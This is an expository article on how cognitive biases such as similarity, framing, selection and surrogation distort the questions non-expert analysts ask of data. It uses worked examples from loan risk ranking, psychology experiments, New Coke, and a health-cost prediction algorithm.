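# Cognitive biases in the questions non-experts ask of data

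## How a decision becomes a question for data

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, such as a rule of logic or the true frequency of an event. Unlike random error, which scatters judgements on both sides of the standard, a bias pushes them in the same direction. In work with data, a bias can enter while someone is still deciding what to ask. They can choose the wrong thing to measure, word the question so that it favours one answer, or leave out cases and options that matter.

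Getting an answer out of a database used to require someone who could write commands in a language such as SQL. Dashboards lowered that barrier, and language models (AI systems trained on text that can write and run analyses) have lowered it much further, so a manager can now type a question and the system writes the command. Mohole and Galhotra (2025), in *VeriMinder*, welcome the wider access but see an urgent need to help users without a background in statistical analysis ask unbiased questions.

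Non-expert analysts are people who analyse data to inform a decision but have no training in statistics or research design, whatever their job title or computer skills. They include a branch manager reading a dashboard, a doctor who knows her patients well but has never studied how to design a comparison, and a database engineer who writes flawless SQL but was never taught how to choose a comparison group. Trained statisticians fall outside the definition, though they make some of the same mistakes, and much of the older writing on wrong questions is about them.

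### From decision question to data query

Getting from a decision to a number involves three formulations. The decision question is what someone needs to decide. The analytical question is what they ask of the data to inform that decision. The data query is the exact instruction that retrieves or calculates the answer.

In an example from Mohole and Galhotra, a financial analyst who has to identify loan accounts at risk asks for "clients with the largest loans". The decision question is which loans the bank should review for risk. The analytical question is which clients have the largest loans. The data query sorts the loan table by amount and returns the top rows.

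The usual problem in turning an analytical question into a data query is ambiguity. In *Asking but Missing*, Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026) give the example "Which districts had the most withdrawals?", which can refer to the number of withdrawals or the total amount withdrawn. They tested twelve language models on questions of this type and counted a program as correct only if its output matched that of a reference program, which stood in for what the user meant. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the reference on 72% of questions, and on 82% when it could first ask for clarification and receive answers. They also had a language model list where programs from three of the systems differed from the reference. It found 2,730 differences, and for 39% of them nothing in the input hinted at the choice in the reference program.

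Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, are less worried by such gaps. Anyone who turns "What is the average summer temperature in Copenhagen?" into a query has to choose a mean or a median, a span of years, and the months that count as summer. Gomm and colleagues regard this as an ordinary division of labour, in which people leave out details they expect the other party to fill in sensibly. They also cite an older idea from information science that people cannot specify exactly what they need to know, because the need comes from a gap in their own knowledge.

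Hand (1994), in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, called translating a client's problem into a statistical question one of the most difficult parts of an analysis. For example, a client might ask which of two treatments, A or B, is better, meaning whether a future patient would score higher on A than on B. In an invented example, three patients would score 2, 4 and 0 on A and 1, 3 and 5 on B, so two of the three do better on A. Many trials, however, can give each patient only one treatment, so they compare different people. If each A score is paired with each B score, A wins only three of the nine pairs. Hand showed that the Wilcoxon test, a standard method for comparing two groups, addresses this comparison between different people, so it can favour B even when most patients would do better on A. Both comparisons are fair readings of "better", and the analyst has to notice that there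 are two.

### Why a correct query cannot repair a wrong question

The loan question has little ambiguity. "Largest" could mean the original amount or the balance still owed, and the analyst has not said how many clients to list. The analyst could easily settle both points, but even an exact query would give the bank a nearly useless result.

Suppose the bank holds 1,000 loans, 85 of them will default, and staff have time to review 100.

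| Loans reviewed | Defaults among them | Share of all 85 defaults found | Default rate in the other 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 largest | 4 | 4.7% | 9.0% |
| 100 drawn at random (on average) | 8.5 | 10.0% | 8.5% |
| 100 with a missed payment | 50 | 58.8% | 3.9% |

An analyst who asks for the largest loans finds 4 of 85 defaults, fewer than half as many as a random draw would find, while one who asks for loans with a missed payment finds 50. Both queries can run correctly, and the 100 loans on the first list are among the largest. The first analyst's mistake was to assume, before writing the query, that large loans are risky. Improving the sorting command can't correct that assumption, and nothing on the list looks odd.

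Real data suggest that the direction of the example is plausible, at least for student loans. Liberty Street Economics' *Looking at Student Loan Defaults through a Larger Window* (2015), a post by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, followed American borrowers who took out their last student loan in 2009. By the end of 2014, nearly 34% of those who owed less than $5,000 had defaulted, compared with 18% of those who owed more than $100,000. Current totals show the same pattern. Federal Student Aid (2026), the US government's student loan office, reports that about nine million of 40.9 million borrowers (22%) are in default, but they owe $220 billion of the $1.64 trillion portfolio (13%). That is roughly $24,000 per borrower in default, compared with an average of about $40,000 for all borrowers. The relation between loan size and default might be different for a bank that lends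 to businesses, so a careful analyst would check it in the bank's own records.

Missed payments are a better-supported warning sign. The international accounting rules for lenders, quoted in IFRS's *Significant increases in credit risk*, include a rebuttable presumption that credit risk has risen significantly once a payment is more than 30 days late. But asking about missed payments has limits too. It overlooks 35 of the 85 defaults in the example, and it works best close to the event. Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026) looked back at Americans who had newly defaulted on federal student loans, which takes 270 days of missed payments. Only about one in four had been behind in 2019, before the pandemic pause on repayments. Nearly half had not yet borrowed then or had no payment due. A search for late payers in 2019 would have overlooked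 most of the people who later defaulted.

Whether "largest loans" is the wrong question depends on the decision. If the bank cares about how much money it loses rather than how many loans fail, a large default matters more than a small one. In the constructed example, the 4 large defaults outweigh the other 50 if they are, on average, more than 12.5 times as big (50 divided by 4), assuming the bank recovers the same share of each. Ranking loans by expected loss, the probability of default multiplied by the amount the bank would lose, would serve that aim even better. "At risk" could refer to either aim, so someone has to ask which one the bank has.

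Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added "giving the right answer to the wrong problem" to the two standard errors of hypothesis testing (seeing an effect that is not there, and missing one that is). Kimball blamed poor communication between researcher and statistician, and pointed out that only the corrected cases come to light. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, treated the error as a probability: how likely it is that someone has solved a different problem from the one that needed solving. A non-expert analyst at a dashboard is both researcher and statistician, so the conversation that might have exposed the error never takes place.

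### What an analytical question fixes

Anyone who phrases a question for data decides five things, usually without noticing: what to measure, how to word the question, which cases to examine and what to compare them with, what answer to expect, and which options and explanations to consider.

In the loan example, the question is about loan size, but the decision depends on the chance of default. One of Kimball's cases shows how easily even a technical person can make this kind of mistake. An engineer brought a statistician 19 particle diameters, explained that the method could not detect anything smaller, and asked for the mean and variance of the sizes. The statistician gave the engineer a paper on incomplete samples of that kind. But the engineer's procedure had fixed the diameters in advance and measured the percentage of particles larger than each one. The mistake was noticed only because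 one of the engineer's calculations came out far beyond the range of a printed table. A list of large loans contains no impossible number that would reveal the mistake.

The wording of a question can matter even when it asks for the right quantity. "How many of our 100 largest loans went bad?" and "How many of our 100 largest loans stayed good?" have answers, 4 and 96, that give the same information, but a manager may well find one more worrying than the other. Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change in people's responses caused by how a question is put when the facts are the same.

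The choice of cases limits what an analyst can learn. Someone who looks only at the 100 largest loans sees a default rate of 4% but can't tell whether that is high without seeing the other 900 loans, where the rate is 9%. Experts face the same choice in a subtler form. Hand describes a trial of two drugs for stomach ulcers in which 11 patients in each group dropped out because of side effects. Among the patients who finished, 11 of 18 (61%) recovered on one drug and 13 of 15 (87%) on the other. Counting the dropouts as failures lowers the rates to 11 of 29 (38%) and 13 of 26 (50%). Hand treats both analyses as legitimate. A researcher who wants to know what the drug does to people who take it will leave out the dropouts, while a doctor who wants to know what happens after prescribing it will count them.

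The question can also reflect the answer the analyst already has in mind. A request for the largest loans assumes that large loans are the riskiest, and the result can't contradict this because it contains only large loans. The 4 defaults on the list may even look like support. A neutral question, one that does not presume or favour an answer, would be "How does the default rate differ between small, medium and large loans?" The results would then show if size makes no difference or if smaller loans default more often.

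The options and explanations that a question leaves out are the hardest part to notice, because the output shows no sign of them. Borrowers default after losing a job, after a rise in the interest rate, or after taking on other debts, and a table of loan sizes contains none of this. The bank might also do something other than review files, such as telephoning every client in the week after a first missed payment. An analyst who has asked only about loan size has no figures to evaluate that plan.

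The five parts overlap in practice. An analyst who replaces loan size with missed payments changes both the quantity and the cases, which helps explain how Mohole and Galhotra could link three biases from their list of 53 (similarity, framing and selection) to a five-word request.

### What it means to change a conclusion

A biased question does harm only to the extent that it changes a number, a belief or a decision, and a change in one does not always change the others.

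In the ulcer trial, counting the dropouts shrinks the gap between the drugs from 26 percentage points to 12. The second drug leads either way, so a doctor could see both tables and still believe the same drug is better. In the loan example, the belief changes as well as the number, from "our big clients are the danger" to "our late payers are". The decision also changes if the staff now open different files. It would not change if they had time to review all 1,000 loans, or if a regulator required them to start with the largest regardless of the data.

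Medical researchers drew similar distinctions for scans. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991) arranges the evidence in six levels, from the technical quality of the image up to costs and benefits for society. The middle levels are the accuracy of the diagnosis, the effect on the doctor's thinking and the effect on the treatment plan. Success at a lower level is necessary for success higher up but does not guarantee it. Questions put to data mostly follow this order, with the important exception that a framing effect can change a belief, and then a decision, while every number stays the same.

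Researchers can get different numbers from the same data and still reach the same conclusion. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports a large project in which at least five researchers independently reanalysed the original data from each of 100 published studies to test one claim per study. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original, within 0.05 of Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within groups (about 0.2 is small and 0.8 large). Yet 74% led to the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. The researchers all worked on the question they received, so these figures measure the influence of choices in the analysis, not choices in the question. The figures also don't show how the results would affect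 decisions, since none of the reanalysts had a decision to make.

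## How biases in questions are classified

Mohole and Galhotra took their three labels for the loan question from a list of 53 biases. Other researchers' lists are longer or shorter and group biases in different ways, such as by the cause of an error, the task in which it appears, or the remedy that might prevent it. As a result, the same word can mean different things in two lists, and one mistake can have several names.

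### What the main schemes sort by

Mohole and Galhotra divide their 53 biases into five groups: memory (8), statistical (9), confidence (8), methodological (12), and framing and contextual (16). They wrote the list for a language model that searches users' questions for pitfalls. The groups follow no single principle. "Memory" refers to a mental faculty, "methodological" to a way of working, and "framing and contextual" largely to how a problem is presented. Anchoring, the tendency for a first number to influence later estimates, is in the methodological group with selection bias, although it has little to do with research methods. Mohole and Galhotra acknowledge that their list is mainly Western and may need adapting to other cultures and fields.

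*A Task-based Taxonomy of Cognitive Biases for Information Visualization* (Dimara, Franconeri and colleagues, 2018) sorts 154 biases by task to help people who design charts. The researchers began with the 176 entries on Wikipedia's list, looked for an experiment that had tested each one, and noted what the participants did. The seven groups are: estimating a quantity (33), choosing between options (33), assessing whether a hypothesis is true (11), explaining the cause of an event (12), recalling (39), reporting an opinion (21), and other (5).

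They avoided sorting biases by cause because psychologists don't agree on the causes. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who introduced the term "cognitive bias", grouped biases by the rule of thumb people seem to follow, such as judging an event to be likely when examples come easily to mind. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that these rules are vague and hard to prove wrong. Tasks are easier to observe than rules of thumb, but none of the seven task groups covers deciding what to ask, so a biased question has no obvious place in the scheme.

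In *Toward a Synthesis of Cognitive Biases*, Hilbert (2012) starts from a cause and shows mathematically that noise in memory is enough to produce eight known biases. Suppose that 10 of a bank's 100 clients pay late, and that a manager misremembers one in ten late payers as punctual and one in ten punctual clients as late. The manager correctly remembers 9 of the late payers but also remembers 9 of the 90 punctual clients as late, for a total of 18, nearly twice the true number. The mix-ups are random for each client, but they produce a systematic error in the total. In general, if p is the true share and e is the rate of mix-ups, the remembered share is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. For any e between 0 and ½, this is closer to one half than p is, unless p is exactly one half. People overestimate rare things and underestimate common ones, a pattern psychologists call conservatism.

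Hilbert argues only that noise is sufficient to produce the biases, so emotions or rules of thumb may contribute too. Economists have continued this work. *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics* (Enke, 2024) reviews research that traces many separate anomalies to a few ways people simplify problems, including noisy approximation. *Noise and Bias*, the abstract of an economics seminar, describes a model in which people combine imprecise calculation with simpler shortcuts. Such theories help explain why a manager might have a wrong impression of the clients before asking anything. But Hilbert's eight biases do not include similarity, framing or selection.

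Managers are more likely to have come across the SEEDS model. *Breaking Bias Updated* (Lieberman, Rock and colleagues, 2015) sorts about 150 biases into five groups: similarity, expedience (quick and easy judgements), experience (taking one's own view for the truth), distance (favouring what is near in space or time) and safety (avoiding losses). Each group has its own remedies. Lieberman and colleagues started from research on the brain and arrived at the groups by "trial and error".

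The table shows where three of these schemes place four biases that matter for questions.

| Bias | Mohole and Galhotra | Dimara and colleagues | SEEDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Memory | No entry | A whole group, with a different meaning |
| Framing | Framing and contextual | Choosing between options | Safety |
| Selection | Methodological | No entry | No entry |
| Confirmation | Confidence | Assessing a hypothesis | Expedience |

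### Where the labels disagree

Hilbert complains that researchers often give one bias several names and several biases the same name. "Similarity", for example, has at least three meanings.

In SEEDS, similarity means preferring people like oneself. NeuroLeadership Institute's *The 5 Biggest Biases That Affect Decision-Making* (2023), a guide from the organisation behind the model, gives the example of managers who hire people who remind them of themselves. In the loan example, similarity means confusing two categories, "largest" and "at risk". A third meaning, judging probability by resemblance, comes from Tversky and Kahneman. They described Linda to participants as a bright, outspoken woman concerned with social justice. Many thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank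 teller. Judging by resemblance could also explain the loan mistake, if a large loan looks to the analyst like a typical dangerous one, but a preference for people like oneself does not.

The loan mistake doesn't obviously involve memory either, though Mohole and Galhotra list similarity under memory. The placement may come from an older scheme. In 2006 Arnott grouped 37 biases for designers of decision-support software. According to CO2 Coaching's *Understanding Decision Bias*, Arnott's memory group consists of hindsight, imaginability, recall, search, similarity and testimony. Mohole and Galhotra's memory group starts with the same six names in the same order.

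Selection bias differs from the other entries because it is a property of a sample. A customer survey can have it because unhappy customers didn't reply, and the cognitive failure is not noticing that they are missing. In *Warning, Bias May Occur*, Wall, Blaha and colleagues separate bias that enters when people collect data from bias that analysts bring to it. Their list of analysts' biases includes "absence of evidence", which they illustrate with someone who filters out part of the data, forgets having done so, and makes later decisions as if nothing were missing. An analyst who remembers the filter can use the filtered data safely.

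Mohole and Galhotra also use "framing" in a different sense. They apply it to the loan question because asking about size changes which records the query returns, whereas a framing effect leaves the facts the same.

### Three labels for one mistake

Changing one part of the loan question at a time can show whether it contains three mistakes or one. Rewording "clients with the largest loans" as "our biggest borrowers" doesn't help. Including every loan, still sorted by size, gives the bank a longer list in the same unhelpful order. But asking about missed payments instead of size removes all three of Mohole and Galhotra's objections. So the three labels seem to describe a single mistake, the assumption that large loans are risky.

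The selection label fits worst. Mohole and Galhotra object that large loans are not representative of the risky accounts, but a list of loans for review doesn't have to be representative. It should contain the loans most likely to default, which will differ greatly from the bank's lending as a whole. The selection does harm only when someone uses the list to draw conclusions about loans that are not on it.

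Another list, by Dimara and colleagues, includes illusory correlation, which is seeing a relationship that does not exist, and surrogation, which is treating a measure as if it were the thing it was meant to measure. Both describe the loan analyst reasonably well.

The analyst may also have no cognitive bias at all. Dimara and colleagues use a stricter definition by the psychologist Rüdiger Pohl, under which a bias must also be involuntary and difficult or impossible to avoid, unlike an ordinary misunderstanding. An analyst who had never seen default figures, and who would drop the idea after seeing them, just had a false belief. One question from one person isn't enough to tell a bias from a false belief, and even a long record of someone's behaviour may not be. Wall and colleagues propose measuring bias from the way analysts click through data, but they stress that a pattern of clicks does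 not show which bias produced it.

Using several labels can still be useful. Mohole and Galhotra's software suggests better questions, and each label can prompt a different one. "Selection" might lead the analyst to look at small loans, and "similarity" to check whether size and risk go together. The overlap between labels matters little for that purpose, but it matters more when counting how common each bias is, because one bad question would count three times.

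### What makes a label useful

Two people who read a biased question independently should choose the same label for it, and the label should suggest how to repair the question.

None of the four schemes comes with a figure for the first test. Mohole and Galhotra report agreement using a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, but they measured how consistently users rated the software (0.77 on whether it improved the analysis) and how consistently two data analysts ranked it against alternatives (0.86 to 0.96). These figures don't show whether two people would both call the loan question a case of similarity bias. In Dimara and colleagues' project, one person labelled the tasks and two others proposed changes until all three were satisfied, so independent agreement was not measured.

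The closest evidence comes from medicine. For *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues asked 37 physicians, all members of a society devoted to improving diagnosis, to identify the cognitive biases in eight ambiguous cases each. The physicians did not agree on which biases were present, and they found twice as many when the outcome of a case implied a wrong diagnosis.

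Raters could well agree more about biases in questions than in diagnoses, because a diagnosis involves many more steps than a one-line question. But knowing the outcome probably affects how they judge questions too. Anyone who has read that few of the bank's largest loans defaulted will find the analyst's question obviously biased, while someone who saw only the question might think it sensible. In a fair test, raters would label questions before seeing any results.

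SEEDS focuses more on correcting biases than the other schemes do, but people who understand its labels differently can end up with the wrong remedy. An analyst who hears "similarity bias" and looks up the SEEDS remedy will read about finding common ground with people who seem different, which doesn't help with loans. The remedies for expedience suit the problem much better. Lieberman and colleagues recommend laying out the logic of a decision step by step and looking for flaws, with a manager's encouragement. An analyst who did this would have to write down "large loans are riskier" as a step, and might then check it.

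### Biases and the five parts of a question

When the goal is to repair a question, it makes sense to sort biases by the part that has to change. The table does this for the five parts of an analytical question. The spending question adapts an example from Mohole and Galhotra, the navigation question comes from Dimara and colleagues, and the others are invented.

| Part of the question | Biases | Business question | Public-sector question |
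|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Similarity (confusing two categories), surrogation | "Which sales staff make the most calls?" (to find the best sellers) | "Which spending categories are the largest?" (to decide what to cut) |
| How to word it | Framing effect | "How many customers did we lose after the price rise?" | "How many patients waited more than four hours?" |
| Which cases to examine and compare | Selection bias, absence of evidence | "Do drivers with our new navigation system have more accidents than other drivers?" | "How many people who finished the training course found a job?" |
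| What answer to expect | Confirmation bias, congruence bias | "Which regions show that our advertising worked?" | "How much has the new speed limit reduced road deaths?" |
| Which options and explanations to consider | Availability bias | "How many of the customers who left were paying our highest price?" | "How much would a second car park shorten the queues in the centre?" |

Some of the problems are hard to see from the question alone. The largest spending category may be one that the government can't cut, while a smaller one may contain a cost that is easy to remove. In the navigation example, most drivers who chose the new system were risk-takers, so its users had more accidents overall even though it made both careful and risk-taking drivers safer. The training question leaves out everyone who dropped out of the course and similar people who never enrolled, who may have found jobs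 anyway. Customers may have left because of late deliveries. Better buses might shorten the queues more than a car park would.

A question can fit more than one row. Congruence bias means testing one's own hypothesis without considering alternatives, so it affects both the expected answer and the explanations considered. The speed limit question presumes a reduction and leaves out other possible causes, such as safer cars. Asking how road deaths changed on similar roads with and without the new limit would largely address both problems. A practical rule for choosing a row is to look for the smallest change that would make the question useful for the decision. For the loan question, that change is replacing "largest" with a measure of risk, which puts it in the first row. Nobody has tested whether two raters using this rule would agree.

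The rows also group together biases with different causes. Lieberman and colleagues describe a distance bias in a sales representative who mostly visits clients in the home city, although there are much bigger clients elsewhere in the territory. If the representative then asks "What do my clients order most?" using only the records of those visits, the answer will leave out the bigger clients. The same gap would appear if someone had filtered the other cities out of a dashboard and forgotten about it. Adding the missing clients back fixes the problem in both cases.

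## How similarity leads people to measure the wrong thing

An analyst who looks for a bank's risky loans among its largest ones shows similarity bias, because the analyst has replaced the bank's question with an easier one that resembles it. Psychologists worked out how people make this substitution from experiments in which participants made judgements without data to consult. Accounting researchers later found something similar in managers, and the best-documented harm is in health care.

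### How an easier question replaces a hard one

Kahneman and Frederick (2002) called this process attribute substitution in *Representativeness Revisited*. Kahneman's Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), gives the example of someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. Few people know, but they can easily tell whether examples of quick break-ups come to mind, so they judge that instead and turn the impression into a proportion. The quantity they meant to judge is the target attribute, and the one they judged is the heuristic attribute. The substitution requires a heuristic attribute that is related to the target and comes to mind much more readily. In a database, the nearest equivalent of coming readily to mind is having a column of its own, as loan size does and the chance of default usually doesn't.

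People rarely notice the swap because they check quick answers only lightly. Kahneman illustrates this with a puzzle: if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much is the ball? The answer is 5 cents, but 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students got it wrong. Nearly everyone thinks of 10 cents first, though simple subtraction would rule it out.

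The classic test of substitution is in Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They wrote a sketch of a fictional graduate student, Tom W., who was orderly, fond of science fiction and not very interested in other people. One group of 65 people ranked nine fields of study by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. A second group of 114 psychology graduate students ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. A third group of 69 never saw the sketch and estimated the percentage of graduate students in each field. The table gives the average answers for three of the fields, with a rank of 1 for the most similar or most likely.

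| Field | Estimated share of students | Similarity rank | Likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

Across all nine fields, the likelihood rankings correlated 0.97 with the similarity rankings and −0.65 with the estimated shares. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education. With 20 humanities and education students for every 7 in computer science, the sketch would have to fit computer science students almost three times as often to make the two fields equally likely. The psychology students had little faith in the sketch, which they knew came from personality tests taken at school. They estimated that such tests would identify a student's field only 23% of the time.

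They probably also knew which fields were large. In a follow-up, participants ranked the fields for "Don", knowing only that he was a first-year graduate student. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.74 with the estimated shares. People stopped using what they knew about the size of each field once they had a description to match.

Some participants may have taken "likely" to mean "similar". Kahneman finds this implausible for educated people, and argues that they understood the question but failed to notice that they were answering a different one. On his account, people who do notice revise their answer or drop it. One way to tell substitution from an ordinary false belief could therefore be to ask the loan analyst, before any figures are available, "Do you think large loans default more often?" An analyst with a false belief would say yes, while one who had merely substituted one question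 for another would hesitate.

The attribute people substitute can also be whatever they were just thinking about. Kahneman describes a survey in which students rated their happiness and reported how many dates they had been on in the past month. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first. If dashboards work the same way, users are likely to substitute the figure on the opening screen for whatever they came to find out.

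All of these participants were answering questions, though. Kahneman and Tversky did not test how people choose what to look up, as an analyst must.

### Measures that take the place of goals

Firms often turn a broad aim, such as customer loyalty, into a number, such as a satisfaction score. Managers who mistake the number for the aim are engaging in surrogation. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) drew on attribute substitution to predict that surrogation would be most common when a manager's pay depended on a single measure of the aim, and less common when it depended on several. Two experiments supported both predictions. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, by the same researchers, found less surrogation among people who had helped choose the strategy.

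Managers who are paid to hit a number have an ordinary reason to chase it, even though they may know it isn't the goal. Pay doesn't explain the effect of helping to choose the strategy as easily. That effect fits better with the view in UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* that managers drift towards measures unintentionally, because measures are easier to grasp than strategies. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* offers some support. In this brain-scanning experiment, regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were also more active when participants read about measures than when they read about strategies. Participants who took longer to respond showed less surrogation, although this doesn't prove that slowing people down would reduce it.

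Customer ratings are a common example. A garage owner who wants to know who the best mechanics are might ask, "Which mechanics have the highest ratings?" Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) points out that customers can rate only what they notice right away. They can tell whether the mechanic was friendly, but a poor brake repair may not show for months. The owner could end up giving a bonus to the friendliest mechanic instead of the best one.

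A measure can be accurate and still be about the wrong thing, as Coca-Cola found with New Coke. In the early 1980s the company ran taste tests with nearly 200,000 people, who preferred a new, sweeter formula to the old one. It replaced the old drink with the new one in April 1985, but so many customers protested that it brought the original back 79 days later. Coca-Cola has since acknowledged that the tests did not measure how attached people were to the original.

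The company had to decide whether to stop selling the old drink, but the tests measured which flavour people liked better. The two questions are related because taste is one reason people buy a drink. But suppose that 55 of every 100 customers slightly prefer the new taste and 10 would stop buying if the old drink disappeared. A taste test would show the new formula winning 55 to 45 but would not detect the 10 lost customers. Doubling the number of tasters would make the estimate of 55 more precise, but the test still wouldn't measure how many customers would leave.

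### Predicting cost instead of illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Because places are expensive, they use software to predict who will need the most care. By industry estimates, they apply such software to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

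The algorithm scored patients by predicting their medical costs for the following year, and its predictions were accurate. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Costs reflect the care people receive as well as the care they need, and Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible causes such as poor transport, the demands of work and child care, and lower trust in doctors. Removing race from the data could not have solved the problem, because the algorithm already excluded it.

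To estimate the effect on who was selected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the proportion of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

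| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group, to 26.7%, but made the group less useful for finding the most expensive patients. The simulation's figure of 46.5% relied on patients' actual conditions, which a model has to predict, so 26.7% is probably a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

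Doctors' judgement made little difference to the share of Black patients in the programme. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% who would have been if staff had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

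This is strong evidence that the choice of target can change who gets help, but weaker evidence of a cognitive bias, because the researchers did not study how the developers chose the target. The developers had sensible reasons for predicting cost. Insurers record it carefully, sicker people cost more on average, and one purpose of the programme was to save money. Predicting cost was also the industry's habit, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they did so.

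A hospital wants to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme, and even chronic conditions are an imperfect measure of that. The benefit depends on how patients would do with the programme and without it. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that mismatches of this kind are more pervasive than unrepresentative data. Decision makers usually care about what would happen under different circumstances, but records contain only what did happen. For example, a patient who stayed well because a nurse telephoned every week will look in the data like someone who doesn't need a nurse.

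### Choosing comparison cases by resemblance

Resemblance also affects which past cases people compare with a new one. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked political science students how the United States should respond to an invented international crisis. He gave them versions that differed in details irrelevant to the decision. In one, officials held a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall and refugees fled in boxcars. In another, the hall was named after Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State during much of the Vietnam War, and the refugees fled in small boats. Students who read the version reminiscent of the Second World War recommended a more forceful response.

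A business planning to open a shop in a former bank might make the same mistake by asking "How did our Leeds shop do in its first year?" because the Leeds shop is also in a former bank. The Leeds sales figures may be accurate, but local rents and competitors probably matter more than the building's history.

Memory makes the problem worse, because the cases that come to mind are often unusual. In *The least likely of times* (2005), some participants recalled any instance of a type of event, while others deliberately recalled an untypical one. Both groups recalled equally untypical instances, but only the first group then made extreme forecasts of how they would feel about a future event. The others knew their example was untypical and presumably allowed for it.

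Investors have the same difficulty with past deals. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, in *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (2012), studied private-equity investors, who buy companies in order to sell them at a profit. Decisions based on a reference class, a broad set of comparable past cases, turned out better than decisions based on a few deals that the investor knew well. For example, an investor considering a chain of bakeries might remember one that tripled in value. Suppose the investor's firm has bought ten small food chains, including that one, and that three of the others grew in value by half and six lost half. The average return on the ten is 5%, but an investor who relied on the remembered deal would expect 200%.

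Similarity can still be useful once the set of comparison cases is fixed. In McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, Lovallo describes forecasting films' earnings using little more than a poster and a line or two of description. The forecasts used ratings of how similar each new film was to 40 others. With a fixed set, a forecaster can't leave out the flops.

Governments have adopted the idea for public works. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, reports that the American Planning Association endorsed reference class forecasting in 2005, after research into how inaccurate demand forecasts for such projects had been. A planner forecasting ridership on a new tram line would start with figures from many earlier lines, rather than from the one city most like their own.

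But someone still has to decide which cases belong in the set. The bakery investor could compare the deal with all of the firm's purchases, with food chains or only with bakeries, and each choice relies on a judgement of similarity. In *The outside view*, Collins advises starting from the result for the class and adjusting it cautiously for anything unique about the case. Trying two or three reasonable sets also helps. If the investor would turn down the bakeries with every set, the choice of set doesn't affect the decision.

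### When a proxy is good enough

Costs, ratings and taste tests are all proxies, quantities people measure in place of the one that matters. Analysts can't avoid using proxies. Choi and colleagues describe performance measures as imperfect proxies, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that no single measure captures health. Missed payments are a proxy too, for future default. So using a proxy isn't much of a flaw in a question unless it leads to a worse decision than another measure the analyst could have used.

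Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) recommends describing the ideal target before using the data. An analyst can then measure both the target and the proxy in a small sample. Suppose a council wants to insulate cold homes and knows when every building was built, but not how warm the homes are. It sends inspectors to measure the warmth of 200 homes chosen at random.

| | Cold on inspection | Warm on inspection |
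|---|---|---|
| Old building | 30 | 10 |
| Newer building | 10 | 150 |

If the council only needs to decide where to send inspectors first, the age of the building is a good proxy. Visits to the 40 old buildings would find 30 cold homes, while 40 random visits would find about 8. A mistake means one unnecessary visit, and inspectors can get to the newer buildings later.

Age is a much worse proxy if the council uses it to decide who qualifies for a grant. The quarter of cold homes that are in newer buildings would then get nothing. A badly built recent estate could stay cold for years while the council's figures for old buildings improved.

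The health-cost algorithm had a similar flaw, but a single table for all patients would have hidden it, because costs and illness are fairly well correlated overall. The analyst should therefore make a separate table for each group that the proxy might treat differently. For the hospital, that would have meant comparing the patients the algorithm selected with the sickest patients, separately for Black and White patients.

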